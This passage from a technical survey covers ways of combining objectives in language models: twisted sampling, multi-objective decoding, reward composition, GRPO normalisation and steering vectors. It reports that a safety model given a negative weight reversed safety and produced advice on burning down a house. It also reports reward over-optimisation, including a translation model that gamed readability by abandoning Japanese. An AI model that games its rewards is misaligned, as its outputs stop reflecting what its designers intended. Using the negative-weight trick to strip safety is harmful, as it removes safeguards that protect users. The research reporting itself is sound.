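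Separately trained twists do not combine reliably. Suppose that after opening A, half of the base model's endings satisfy one goal and the other half satisfy a second goal, so none satisfy both. After opening B, each goal holds independently in half of the endings, so a quarter satisfy both. Each twist is 0.5 after either opening, so their product is 0.25 for both A and B, but the correct values are 0 for A and 0.25 for B. If the base model chose A and B equally often, a sampler that relied on the two twists alone would too, and every text that began with A would fail to satisfy both goals. As with guidance in diffusion models, the error comes from using a product of averages where the average of the product is needed. Sequential Monte Carlo can still use the two twists as a rough guide and remove the failed drafts at the end, but the computation spent on those drafts is wasted.

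Estimating the look-ahead term by trial requires no training. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) generates possible continuations during decoding and uses their probabilities to adjust the choice of token, though for a related target. The program therefore spends computation on text that it never outputs.

### Revising whole texts

Another family of methods works on the whole text at once instead of writing from left to right. COLD, published in 2022, represents a text of fixed length as a sequence of continuous vectors. It adds an energy for fluency to energies for the constraints, runs Langevin dynamics on the sum, and then converts the vectors into words. Every term can influence every position from the start, so there is no look-ahead problem. But each step needs gradients through the language model, and because the vectors must be converted into words,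 the finished text is not an exact sample from the summed energy.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, revise ordinary text instead. Their target is the simplest product, one model multiplied by itself. This power distribution raises the probability of each whole text to a power α and renormalises. Low-temperature sampling is the token-by-token version, which raises each next-token probability to the power α. Karan and Du prove that the two differ, for the same reason as in the example with two experts.

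Their program repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version with a Metropolis correction. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 4 on three benchmarks for mathematics, programming and science. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Sampling method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
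| Low temperature, token by token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Approximate whole-text power | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |

Token-by-token sharpening produced between 68% and 77% of the total gain with no extra computation. The rest of the gain required generating about nine times as many tokens on MATH500, and that multiple grows with answer length.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this computation into training. The method runs sequential Monte Carlo during training and teaches the model to imitate the drafts with the most weight. On 250 problems from MATH500, before this training, the model scored 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with 16 drafts. Afterward it scored 78.4% with one answer, achieving 94% of the gain from using 16 drafts. Anyone who combined drives this way would have to retrain the model for each new combination.

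Their work also shows how easily the weights can fail. When the model wrote its drafts at ordinary temperature, chance alone made the log weights of two drafts differ by about 37 after 64 tokens, so one of the 16 drafts held all the weight. Writing them at low temperature kept the effective number of drafts between 39% and 64% of the total.

### When whole texts are the wrong unit

In one experiment, correcting the token-by-token product made almost no difference. Arzhantsev and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write several separate chains of reasoning about a programming problem, then multiplied the next-token probabilities that followed from each chain to write one final program. They compared this plain multiplication with a version corrected by sequential Monte Carlo using eight drafts. Both methods produced usable code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these and differed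 only in details such as variable names or equivalent rewrites for the other 21. The multiplied distributions all came from one model working on one problem, so they were probably similar at most tokens. The look-ahead term would matter more if the combined drives conflicted.

Exact whole-text products can also be the wrong target. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through 100 derivations, each with probability 0.5%, and a wrong answer through one derivation with probability 5%. The correct answer is ten times as likely. Squaring the probability of every text gives both answers the same total, 0.0025 (100 × 0.005² for the correct answer and 0.05² for the wrong one), so they become equally likely. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue that whole-text sharpening therefore suits reasoning poorly. On MATH500, Karan and Du's method scored 76.2% with Qwen3-1.7B, against 80.6% for ordinary sampling,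 though it sometimes helped on programming tasks.

The same difficulty affects products of two language models. L counts only endings that match word for word, so two experts that would convey the same message in different words appear to conflict. A drive written as a reward avoids this if it gives every wording of the same message the same score.

### Decoding with several objectives

There is one important case in which multiplying whole-text distributions is exactly right. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, consider several models, each trained for a different reward Rᵢ with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength β for moving away from a common reference model π_ref. Perfect training then gives the tilted distribution

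πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Rᵢ(y)/β)

for each complete response y. Now raise each model's probability to a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and multiply:

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref(y) exp((w₁R₁(y) + w₂R₂(y) + …)/β)

Perfect training on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced this model. A designer can therefore train one model per objective and choose the weights later without using the rewards again.

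The result depends on how the models were trained. If two models were trained with penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, equal weights make the first reward count twice as much as the second. If they started from different reference models, the product contains a blend of the two. For imperfect training, Shi and colleagues bound the loss in performance by 2e^C × ℓ, where C is a limit on how far the models are from the reference and ℓ is the largest error in the log-probability of any whole response. Small errors can add up in ℓ, so that an error of 0.01 per token becomes 5 over 500 tokens. The bound covers only the product over whole responses. The actual decoder averages the logits and picks the highest-scoring token at each step, so it omits the look-ahead term. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may degrade performance and suggest energy-based sampling of whole texts as a likely remedy.

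The penalty preserves information about compromises between objectives. Suppose four responses score 1, −1, 0 and ½ on one objective, and −1, 1, 0 and ½ on another. The fourth response is the best compromise. Without a penalty, the model optimized for the first objective would always write the first response, and the model optimized for the second would always write the second. Swapping the scores of the third and fourth responses would leave both models unchanged, so no method could identify the compromise from the models alone. With the penalty, every response keeps some probability, and the scores can be recovered from these probabilities.

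In the largest test, Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. These models did not share the training that the theory assumes. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1% on coding, against 41.7% for the coding model alone, and its toxicity score fell from 5 to 0.58. With nearly equal weights, toxicity fell to 0.01, but the coding score fell to 22.0%, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

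The weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for helpfulness a weight of 5 and a model trained for safety a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell to −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness model alone. The combination gave enthusiastic advice on burning down a house, although neither model had been trained to be harmful. If a designer adds safety to a system as a separate model, someone else can therefore reverse its effect by giving it a negative weight.

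## Do rewards and learned value functions add?

Guidance adds drives while a model is producing an output. Reinforcement learning builds them in earlier, by changing the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, rewards add exactly if one training run optimises their sum. Value functions learned in separate runs generally do not add, because each is learned as if its own drive will control every later choice.

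### The optimum of penalised training

A short derivation shows why the tilted distribution is the optimum of the usual training objective for language models. A policy π is a rule for choosing what to do, which here means a distribution over responses y to a prompt. With π₀ for the base model, the objective is

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. Now let π* be the tilted distribution:

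π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

With two rewards, the optimum is π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β), renormalised. If π₁ and π₂ are the optima for each reward alone, this equals

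π₁(y) π₂(y) / π₀(y)

up to a constant. It is the composition formula with the base model as the background. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 1% and the two tuned models give it 3% and 2%, its combined weight before renormalising is 3 × 2/1 = 6%.

Like Shi and colleagues' weighted product, the formula requires a shared base, a shared β and complete training. Applying it token by token again omits the look-ahead term.

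### Two rooms

Many agents make a series of choices and collect rewards along the way. They often learn a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. One way to combine several drives is to learn a value function for each and choose the action whose values have the highest sum.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and leave by one exit. Room X has two exits, one worth ten points under drive 1 and the other worth ten points under drive 2. Room Y has a single exit worth six points under each drive.

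| Room | Value for drive 1 | Value for drive 2 | Sum of values | Best total available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

An agent that adds the values enters X and gets 10 points, when it could have had 12. Each value function correctly predicts the points its drive would yield if the agent chose an exit for that drive alone, but the agent can use only one exit.

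The sum of two separate maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum, so adding optimal values can overestimate the true value but never underestimate it. The overestimate is harmful because it differs between options, with 10 points for X and none for Y. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the sum is exact for one-step tasks, where nothing follows the first action, but not for longer ones. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another approximation that needs little computation, which is to take the lower of the two values. That doesn't help here, because it gives 10 for X and 6 for Y.

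Values add if they all describe the same policy. If the agent always leaves X by the first exit, X has a value of 10 for drive 1 and 0 for drive 2, and the total of 10 is correct. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for any weighted sum of rewards, using only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In 2003, Russell and Zimdars built an agent in which each part used its own reward to learn the value of the whole agent's behavior, and the agent reached the best policy for the summed reward. The designer can still write each reward separately, but the parts have to learn their values together.

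### Todorov's exact case

Todorov showed in 2009 that separately solved problems can combine exactly in one special class. The agent has a default behaviour and pays a Kullback–Leibler cost for departing from it. With that cost at strength 1, each situation s has a desirability

z(s) = the average of exp(total reward) over runs of the default behaviour starting from s

and the logarithm of z(s) is the best result the agent can achieve from s, after costs. This is the same quantity as the ideal twist for language models.

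Desirabilities (z) can be added because averages are linear. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) sets out the conditions: the two problems must have the same states, dynamics and rewards along the way, and differ only in their final rewards. If the new final reward satisfies exp(r) = w₁ exp(r₁) + w₂ exp(r₂), then z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ everywhere. The new controller blends the old ones, weighting each by its share of z in the current state, so the controller with better prospects from that state has more influence.

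However, this adds the exponentials of the rewards, so the combined reward stays close to the larger of the two. With equal weights, each exit of room X is worth log(½e¹⁰ + ½), about 9.3, and the exit of Y is worth 6. The agent prefers X, which is what a designer wants if satisfying either drive is enough. Todorov's rule therefore computes "or" exactly. For "and", the desirability is the average of exp(r₁) × exp(r₂), which cannot be calculated from z₁ and z₂ alone.

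### Adding soft values

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, wanted "and", and studied how wrong the simple sum can be. Their agents receive a bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, which amounts to a penalty for leaving a policy that picks every action equally often. The best policy is then

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

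where α sets the size of the bonus. The energy of an action is −Q/α, so adding value functions multiplies the policies. Haarnoja and colleagues average the rewards and the values instead of summing them, which halves the totals for the two rooms.

They proved that the averaged value is never too low, and is too high by at most the accumulated disagreement between the two policies in later situations. Disagreement is measured by the Rényi divergence of order ½, which is −2 log Σ √(π₁π₂), summed over actions. If the policies largely overlap, the error is small. Deterministic policies that choose different actions have an infinite divergence, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

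In the two-room example with α = 1, the averaged values are 10 for X and 6 for Y. The correct values for the averaged reward are 5.7 for X and 6 for Y. The value for X includes a bonus of 0.7 for choosing unpredictably between two equally good exits. The divergence in X is 8.6, so the bound guarantees only that the correct value of X lies between 1.4 and 10. An agent using the averaged values enters X 98% of the time, compared with 42% for an agent using the correct values.

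The goals in their experiments were easier to reconcile. A simulated arm learned to push a cylinder either to a given left–right position or to the bottom of the table, ignoring the other direction in each case. The three combined policies left the cylinder an average of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 from the target corner or edge. Policies trained directly on both goals left it 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 away, so adding the values did not measurably increase the error. An older method that forces each policy into a bell curve gave much less consistent results, with errors for the combined policies ranging from 0.02 to 0.43.

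They also trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and completed 3 of 10 stacks, while the avoidance policy completed none. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10 trials. The avoidance policy's reward also included moving towards the target block, so both policies were trained to move the arm to the same place, which probably made them easier to combine.

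### Correcting for later disagreement

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, turned this bound into an exact correction. For two equally weighted drives, the true value is

Q(s, a) = ½Q₁(s, a) + ½Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

where C measures the disagreement still to come. If the next choice is the last, C is −α log Σ √(π₁π₂) in the situation the action leads to. For longer tasks, it accumulates the disagreement at all later steps, with distant steps discounted. C is the logarithm of a look-ahead term, with its sign reversed.

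In room X, each policy takes its own exit with probability 0.99995 and the other with probability 0.00005. The sum of the square roots is 0.0135, so C is 4.3. Subtracting C from 10 gives the correct value, 5.7. Room Y has only one exit, so both policies take it and C is zero.

Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on tasks much like the two rooms. One place paid the drives (1, 0), another paid (0, 1), and a third paid (0.75, 0.75), so the third was best for the average. They first used a small grid, then moved to simulated bodies:

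- With a point moving on a plane, adding the values performed poorly, and the corrected agent went to the shared reward.
- A jointed arm that used the correction reached for the shared target, while one that added the values mostly reached for a target serving one drive.
- A four-legged "ant" with the correction almost always went to the shared reward, and one that added the values did not.

They also tried a more cautious method, generalised policy improvement. It calculates how much combined reward each existing policy would collect after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest total under any policy. It would choose correctly between the two rooms, because an agent that has entered Y can only leave by the shared exit. It did poorly on the grid, where the best route resembled neither existing policy. This is probably because both old policies would turn back after one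 step towards the shared reward, so the estimates for that step would not include it.

The correction does not always matter. On the grid, simply adding the drives for going left and going up worked well, but adding the drives for left and right produced a policy that failed to commit to either direction.

Hunt and colleagues learned C by reusing the data from training the separate policies, so no new experience was needed. But learning C requires both policies at once and a new estimate for each pair. The researchers report that estimating C becomes much harder with more than two drives. A shortcut that learns C only for equal weights and scales it for other weights did almost as well, except with the moving point.

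### Training once on the sum

Adding the rewards before training avoids the two-room problem, since the agent then learns that X is worth 10 and Y is worth 12. However, each combination needs a new training run. Developers of language models often accept this, and Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) mention in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a developer can still retrain or replace one reward model without changing the others.

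Their own results weaken that advantage. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, only approximates what people want. Past a certain point, raising its score makes the output worse, which is known as over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues looked for this point using two rewards for a dialogue model based on GPT-2. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as informing or asking. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement.

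Training on each reward alone first raised quality and then lowered it. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both scores peaked at a different point from the one given by the two separate peaks. Training to the scores at this joint peak gave better results than training to the scores at the separate peaks, so how far each reward score could safely be raised depended on the other reward. Errors that the reward models share could cause this. If two reward models each overvalue padding by 1 point and β = 1, either one alone multiplies the odds of a padded answer by 2.7, and both together multiply them by 7.4.

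Moskovitz and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights during training to hold each reward near its target score. A later section compares this use of constraints with penalties. The method gave higher quality than fixed weights and held up better when they trained for three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results. The study covers one small model and two rewards, and its method needs occasional access to the true quality measure. Over-optimisation also occurs in newer models and with other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer methods that have no separate reward model and in methods that only select among finished outputs.

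### Making a sum behave like "and"

A sum of rewards lets a very high score on one drive make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed changing each reward before adding it. Their reward models learned from pairs of answers, with the difference between two scores giving the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. They call an answer "good" if it would beat a chosen reference answer, and replace its reward r with

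u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where σ converts log-odds to a probability. The new reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding two of these multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability that the answer is good in both respects. This again requires the two judgements to be independent given the answer.

Suppose answer A beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while answer B beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 9 = 81 for A and 0.82 × 99 ≈ 81 for B, so their raw reward sums are equal. With the transformed rewards, the products are 0.81 and 0.45, and training at β = 1 favours A by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also limits the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies an answer's probability by about 10 with raw rewards and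 by 1.01 with transformed ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the base model's median score on both measures. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards at every distance from the base model, and its two scores were more balanced. The advantage was already present close to the base model, where over-optimisation is slight, which suggests that the "and" behaviour caused part of it.

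The references now serve the same purpose as the weights, and their values depended on which goals were combined. When training for helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the original model's answers. When they added harmlessness, they lowered it to the 75th percentile, because a high reference was harder to reach when training for both goals.

### Rewards with different spreads

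Rewards often come in arbitrary units, and multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as giving it ten times the weight. The more recent work on language models is largely about this problem.

Many developers train models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

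Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, showed that when rewards are added, the one with the largest standard deviation dominates. For independent rewards in a large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. They propose normalising each reward within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

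They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last column shows how often another language model, GPT-4o mini, preferred the translation to the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 36% |
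| Each reward normalised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 69% |

The model trained on the plain sum of the rewards learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. Two other models' translations also became more readable and less accurate under GRPO, though the judge still preferred them to the originals. For one of these models, Qwen, normalising each reward hardly changed either score, but the resulting translations won 89% of comparisons, so the judge must have been responding to something the two rewards did not measure.

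Normalising also makes the relative weight of the drives vary by prompt. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1 on a harm measure and a harmless one scores 0. In a group of 16 with 8 harmful answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalised difference between a harmful and a harmless answer is 2. With one harmful answer in 16, it is 4.1. A fixed weighted sum of the original rewards would keep this difference constant across prompts, so the trained model need not match the tilted distribution for the sum. Wang and colleagues' transformation avoids this problem by converting every reward to a probability, but it needs a suitable reference for each prompt.

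### Separate normalisation in 2026

*GDPO*, an NVIDIA study by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), tested the same remedy on reasoning models and added a further normalisation across the whole training batch. The study notes that plain GRPO also discards information. With two answers in a group, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, so satisfying both goals counts for no more than satisfying one. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large in the second case.

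On a task where models call software tools, separate normalisation raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 points. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also preserves the difference between one goal and two, but a model trained that way never learned the format. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a different kind of language model for accuracy and speed, found that removing separate normalisation made learning noisier and slower and lowered peak performance.

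Even when two rewards have equal influence on training, a model can make faster progress on one than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The models met the length limit within about 100 steps, and their accuracy dropped as they did. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

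The tilted distribution may explain why. Suppose β = 0.05 and 14% of the base model's answers are within the length limit. With the length reward alone, a weight of 0.5 or 1 puts more than 99.9% of answers within the limit, and a weight of 0.25 still puts 96% there. When β is small, most of the range of weights has nearly the same effect.

The length reward worked better when short answers earned it only if they were also correct. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

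| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

After this change, lowering the weight on length steadily relaxed the limit, as a designer would expect. But the length drive now contains the correctness drive, so nobody can write or test the length drive separately.

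In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues first trained with rewards based on tests passed and answer length, then added a reward for code that runs without errors. With separate normalisation, adding the third reward reduced errors on all four benchmarks, for example from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests, but it also lowered the share of tests passed on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With plain GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four. The two methods then had nearly the same pass rates, though separate normalisation still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

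Later work changes the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) found that with equal weights on a tool-calling task, correctness levelled off early while formatting was still changing. This is the reverse of the mathematics case, where the model mastered the simple rule first, so a designer may not know in advance which reward will need more weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight towards the rewards on which the model can still improve.

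Separate normalisation still applies every reward to the entire answer, even when a reward concerns only a few words. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directs each reward to the tokens it depends on. For each reward, the model processes its own answer again with and without the information that the automatic checker uses, and the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive most of that reward's advantage. Training was faster and gave better results than the comparison methods on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints, where a program can check each requirement. A reward for honesty or kindness usually comes from a judgement of the whole answer, which gives the method much less information for identifying the relevant tokens.

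## Can several steering vectors be added inside a language model?

A steering vector changes a model's hidden activations while it generates text, so an operator can switch a drive on or off or change its strength at any moment. Training on a sum of rewards instead produces one fixed model. Adding several vectors takes no more effort than adding one. However, their effects on the logits are guaranteed to add exactly only if the vectors are added at the very end of the network, and designers usually add them near the middle.

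### Building a vector from examples

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, its hidden state h. Each layer computes a change to h and adds it on, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales h to a standard size (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix W, with one row per vocabulary token, to get the logits.

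To build a vector for politeness, a designer collects hidden states at one layer from polite and impolite texts, and subtracts the averages:

v = (average h for polite text) − (average h for impolite text)

As the model generates text, the program replaces h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the two sets of texts match in topic and grammar, those features cancel in the subtraction. Anything that differs along with politeness stays in v, so if the polite examples are also longer, the vector will push towards longer answers too.

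*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common methods. Activation Addition computes a vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position. Most of the experiments below use the second method or a close variant.

### Adding after the last layer

If the vector goes in after the final normalisation, the logits become

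W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The term αWv is a fixed list with one number per token. It changes each token's logit by the same amount at every position, regardless of the preceding text. If the number for "please" is 1 and the number for "now" is 0, the odds of "please" against "now" rise by a factor of about 2.7. The vector therefore acts as an energy term for each token, and a second vector adds a second fixed list.

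A fixed list expresses a value crudely, since it can't distinguish a sincere "sorry" from a sarcastic one. Like any addition of logits, it also leaves out the look-ahead term. In 2024, Han and colleagues made the change depend on the context by learning a matrix for each behaviour and applying it to the final hidden state. Two such matrices still combine exactly, because (M₁ + M₂)h = M₁h + M₂h. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that Han's group used these matrices to control sentiment and toxicity together.

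### The interaction term

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, which are not linear. Let f(h) be the logit of some token, written as a function of the hidden state at the earlier layer. For two small vectors a and b,

f(h + a + b) ≈ f(h) + g·a + g·b + ½aᵀHa + ½bᵀHb + aᵀHb

Here g is the gradient of f, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Testing a alone measures g·a + ½aᵀHa, and testing b alone measures the matching terms for b. The last term, aᵀHb, appears only when both vectors are present. It is the interaction, and four runs of the model are enough to estimate it:

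f(h + a + b) − f(h + a) − f(h + b) + f(h) ≈ aᵀHb

Orthogonal vectors, which meet at right angles, can still interact, though designers often hope they will not. Orthogonality means that aᵀb is zero, but aᵀHb can still be nonzero. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, x and y, and f is their product, xy. Starting from (0, 0), adding either a = (1, 0) or b = (0, 1) alone leaves f at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. A later layer that responds only when two features occur together would behave much like this. Orthogonality would guarantee no interaction if f curved equally in every direction, but there is no reason to expect that of a trained network.

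Strengthening the vectors also increases their interaction faster than their intended effects. Suppose each vector raises f by 1 through its gradient term, and the interaction is −0.5. Doubling both vectors doubles the total of the gradient terms from 2 to 4 but quadruples the interaction to −2, so the share lost rises from a quarter to a half. Adding more vectors also adds more interactions, since two vectors have one pair, while four have six. At high strengths, the terms this approximation leaves out also matter.

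*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of matrix for single vectors, but uses the negative log-probability of a target token instead of its logit. It splits the curvature into two parts. One comes from converting logits into probabilities, and it remains even when the vector is added at the end of the model, because probabilities must add up to one. The other comes from the layers after the vector, so it disappears when the vector is added at the end. Two vectors whose effects on the logits add exactly can therefore still interact in their effect on a probability, as the frankness and harshness rewards did.

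Experiments confirm that orthogonal vectors can interact. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built vectors for several traits in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested them on questions with two possible answers. A trait's score was the logit of the answer that showed the trait minus the logit of the other answer. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. The wealth-seeking vector moved the wealth-seeking score over a range of 1.93 when the short-sightedness vector pushed that trait down, and 1.20 when it pushed it up. Without an interaction, the two ranges would have been the same.

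### Thirty-six writing traits

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown built vectors for 36 stylistic preferences and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tuned each vector by itself, choosing between layers 16 and 20 and looking for the strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Another language model scored both the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. A formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both models. Rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest, even at their best settings.

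They then added pairs of vectors in several ways. The first method made the two vectors orthogonal by removing the second vector's component along the first. Another added each vector at its own tuned layer, and a third averaged the two tuned vectors. The last scaled all vectors to equal length, averaged them and applied one shared strength. The table shows how many points lower the average trait score was than with one vector, and how coherent the text was.

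| Method | Qwen, points lost | Qwen, coherence | Llama, points lost | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Orthogonalising the vectors lost the fewest points on Llama but not on Qwen, and the text was often incoherent on both. The comparison between methods is also imperfect, because Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised the vectors only when both traits had the same tuned layer. For all other pairs, the first three methods were identical. When two traits shared a layer, the "different layers" method moved one vector down by a single layer.

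The lengths of the vectors probably explain much of the difference in coherence. The tuning had already allowed each vector to reduce coherence to 75. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either one, so it pushes the hidden state further than either vector did in its own test. Averaging vectors of equal length avoids this, but each of n vectors gets only 1/n of the shared strength. Subbiah and colleagues set that strength to twice the average length of the original vectors, so each vector gets a coefficient of about 1 when two are combined and about 0.5 when four are combined. When they tuned single vectors, they mostly searched coefficients from 1 to 5.

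Another test added up to four vectors while the model wrote summaries and emails, and a judge scored each preference from −2 to 2. Scores fell as the number of vectors rose, and with four, most methods scored zero or below, meaning no net expression of the requested traits. Only the equal-length methods still produced coherent text. Some of the loss came from the change of task, since many vectors, even when used alone, were weaker on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to build them.

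### A separate layer for each vector

In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots combined vectors for several behaviours into one and found this largely unsuccessful. In 2025, Stolfo and colleagues had more success adding two vectors for instruction-following constraints at different layers, but they tested this on only one model and a small set of prompts. Kang and colleagues suspected that earlier failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths, and tested this on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

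One of their vectors switched the output from English to another language, and another made answers shorter. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best in an early layer and the conciseness vector in a middle one, for instance layers 6 and 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They then added both vectors in the same run, each at its chosen layer. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the scores for language, brevity and relevance, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of 0.45.

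Combining the language and conciseness vectors mostly scored lower than prompting the same models, and the scores varied widely between languages. Combining the language vector with a refusal-related vector, which is closer to orthogonal to it, scored higher than prompting on average in all four models. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest that vectors may need to be orthogonal to be combined, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

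The weak result for conciseness could have causes other than overlap between its vector and the language vectors, which was slight and appeared in late layers, after the program had already added both. The conciseness score counts tokens, and many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. Shortening an answer from 100 tokens to 40 scores 0.6. If the same short answer takes 60 tokens in the target language and the baseline is still the English answer, the score is 0.4, even though the steering was just as effective. Prompting is also hard to beat for this pair, because asking for a short answer in German usually works.

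### Warm but not sycophantic

Ogasawara and colleagues give an example closer to specifying values. A designer wants a counselling system to be warm without being sycophantic, but the two traits have similar directions inside the model. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that displayed each trait.

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
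| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both vectors added | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with levels set separately | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The warmth vector raised warmth by 4.5 percentage points on its own and by 3.5 when the vector against sycophancy was also present, so the interaction on warmth was small. The main problem was a side effect of the vector against sycophancy, which lowered warmth by 35 points on its own. Testing that vector alone would have revealed this if the test had included a measure of warmth.

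The method in the last row sets each trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. It writes the hidden state as

h = r + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

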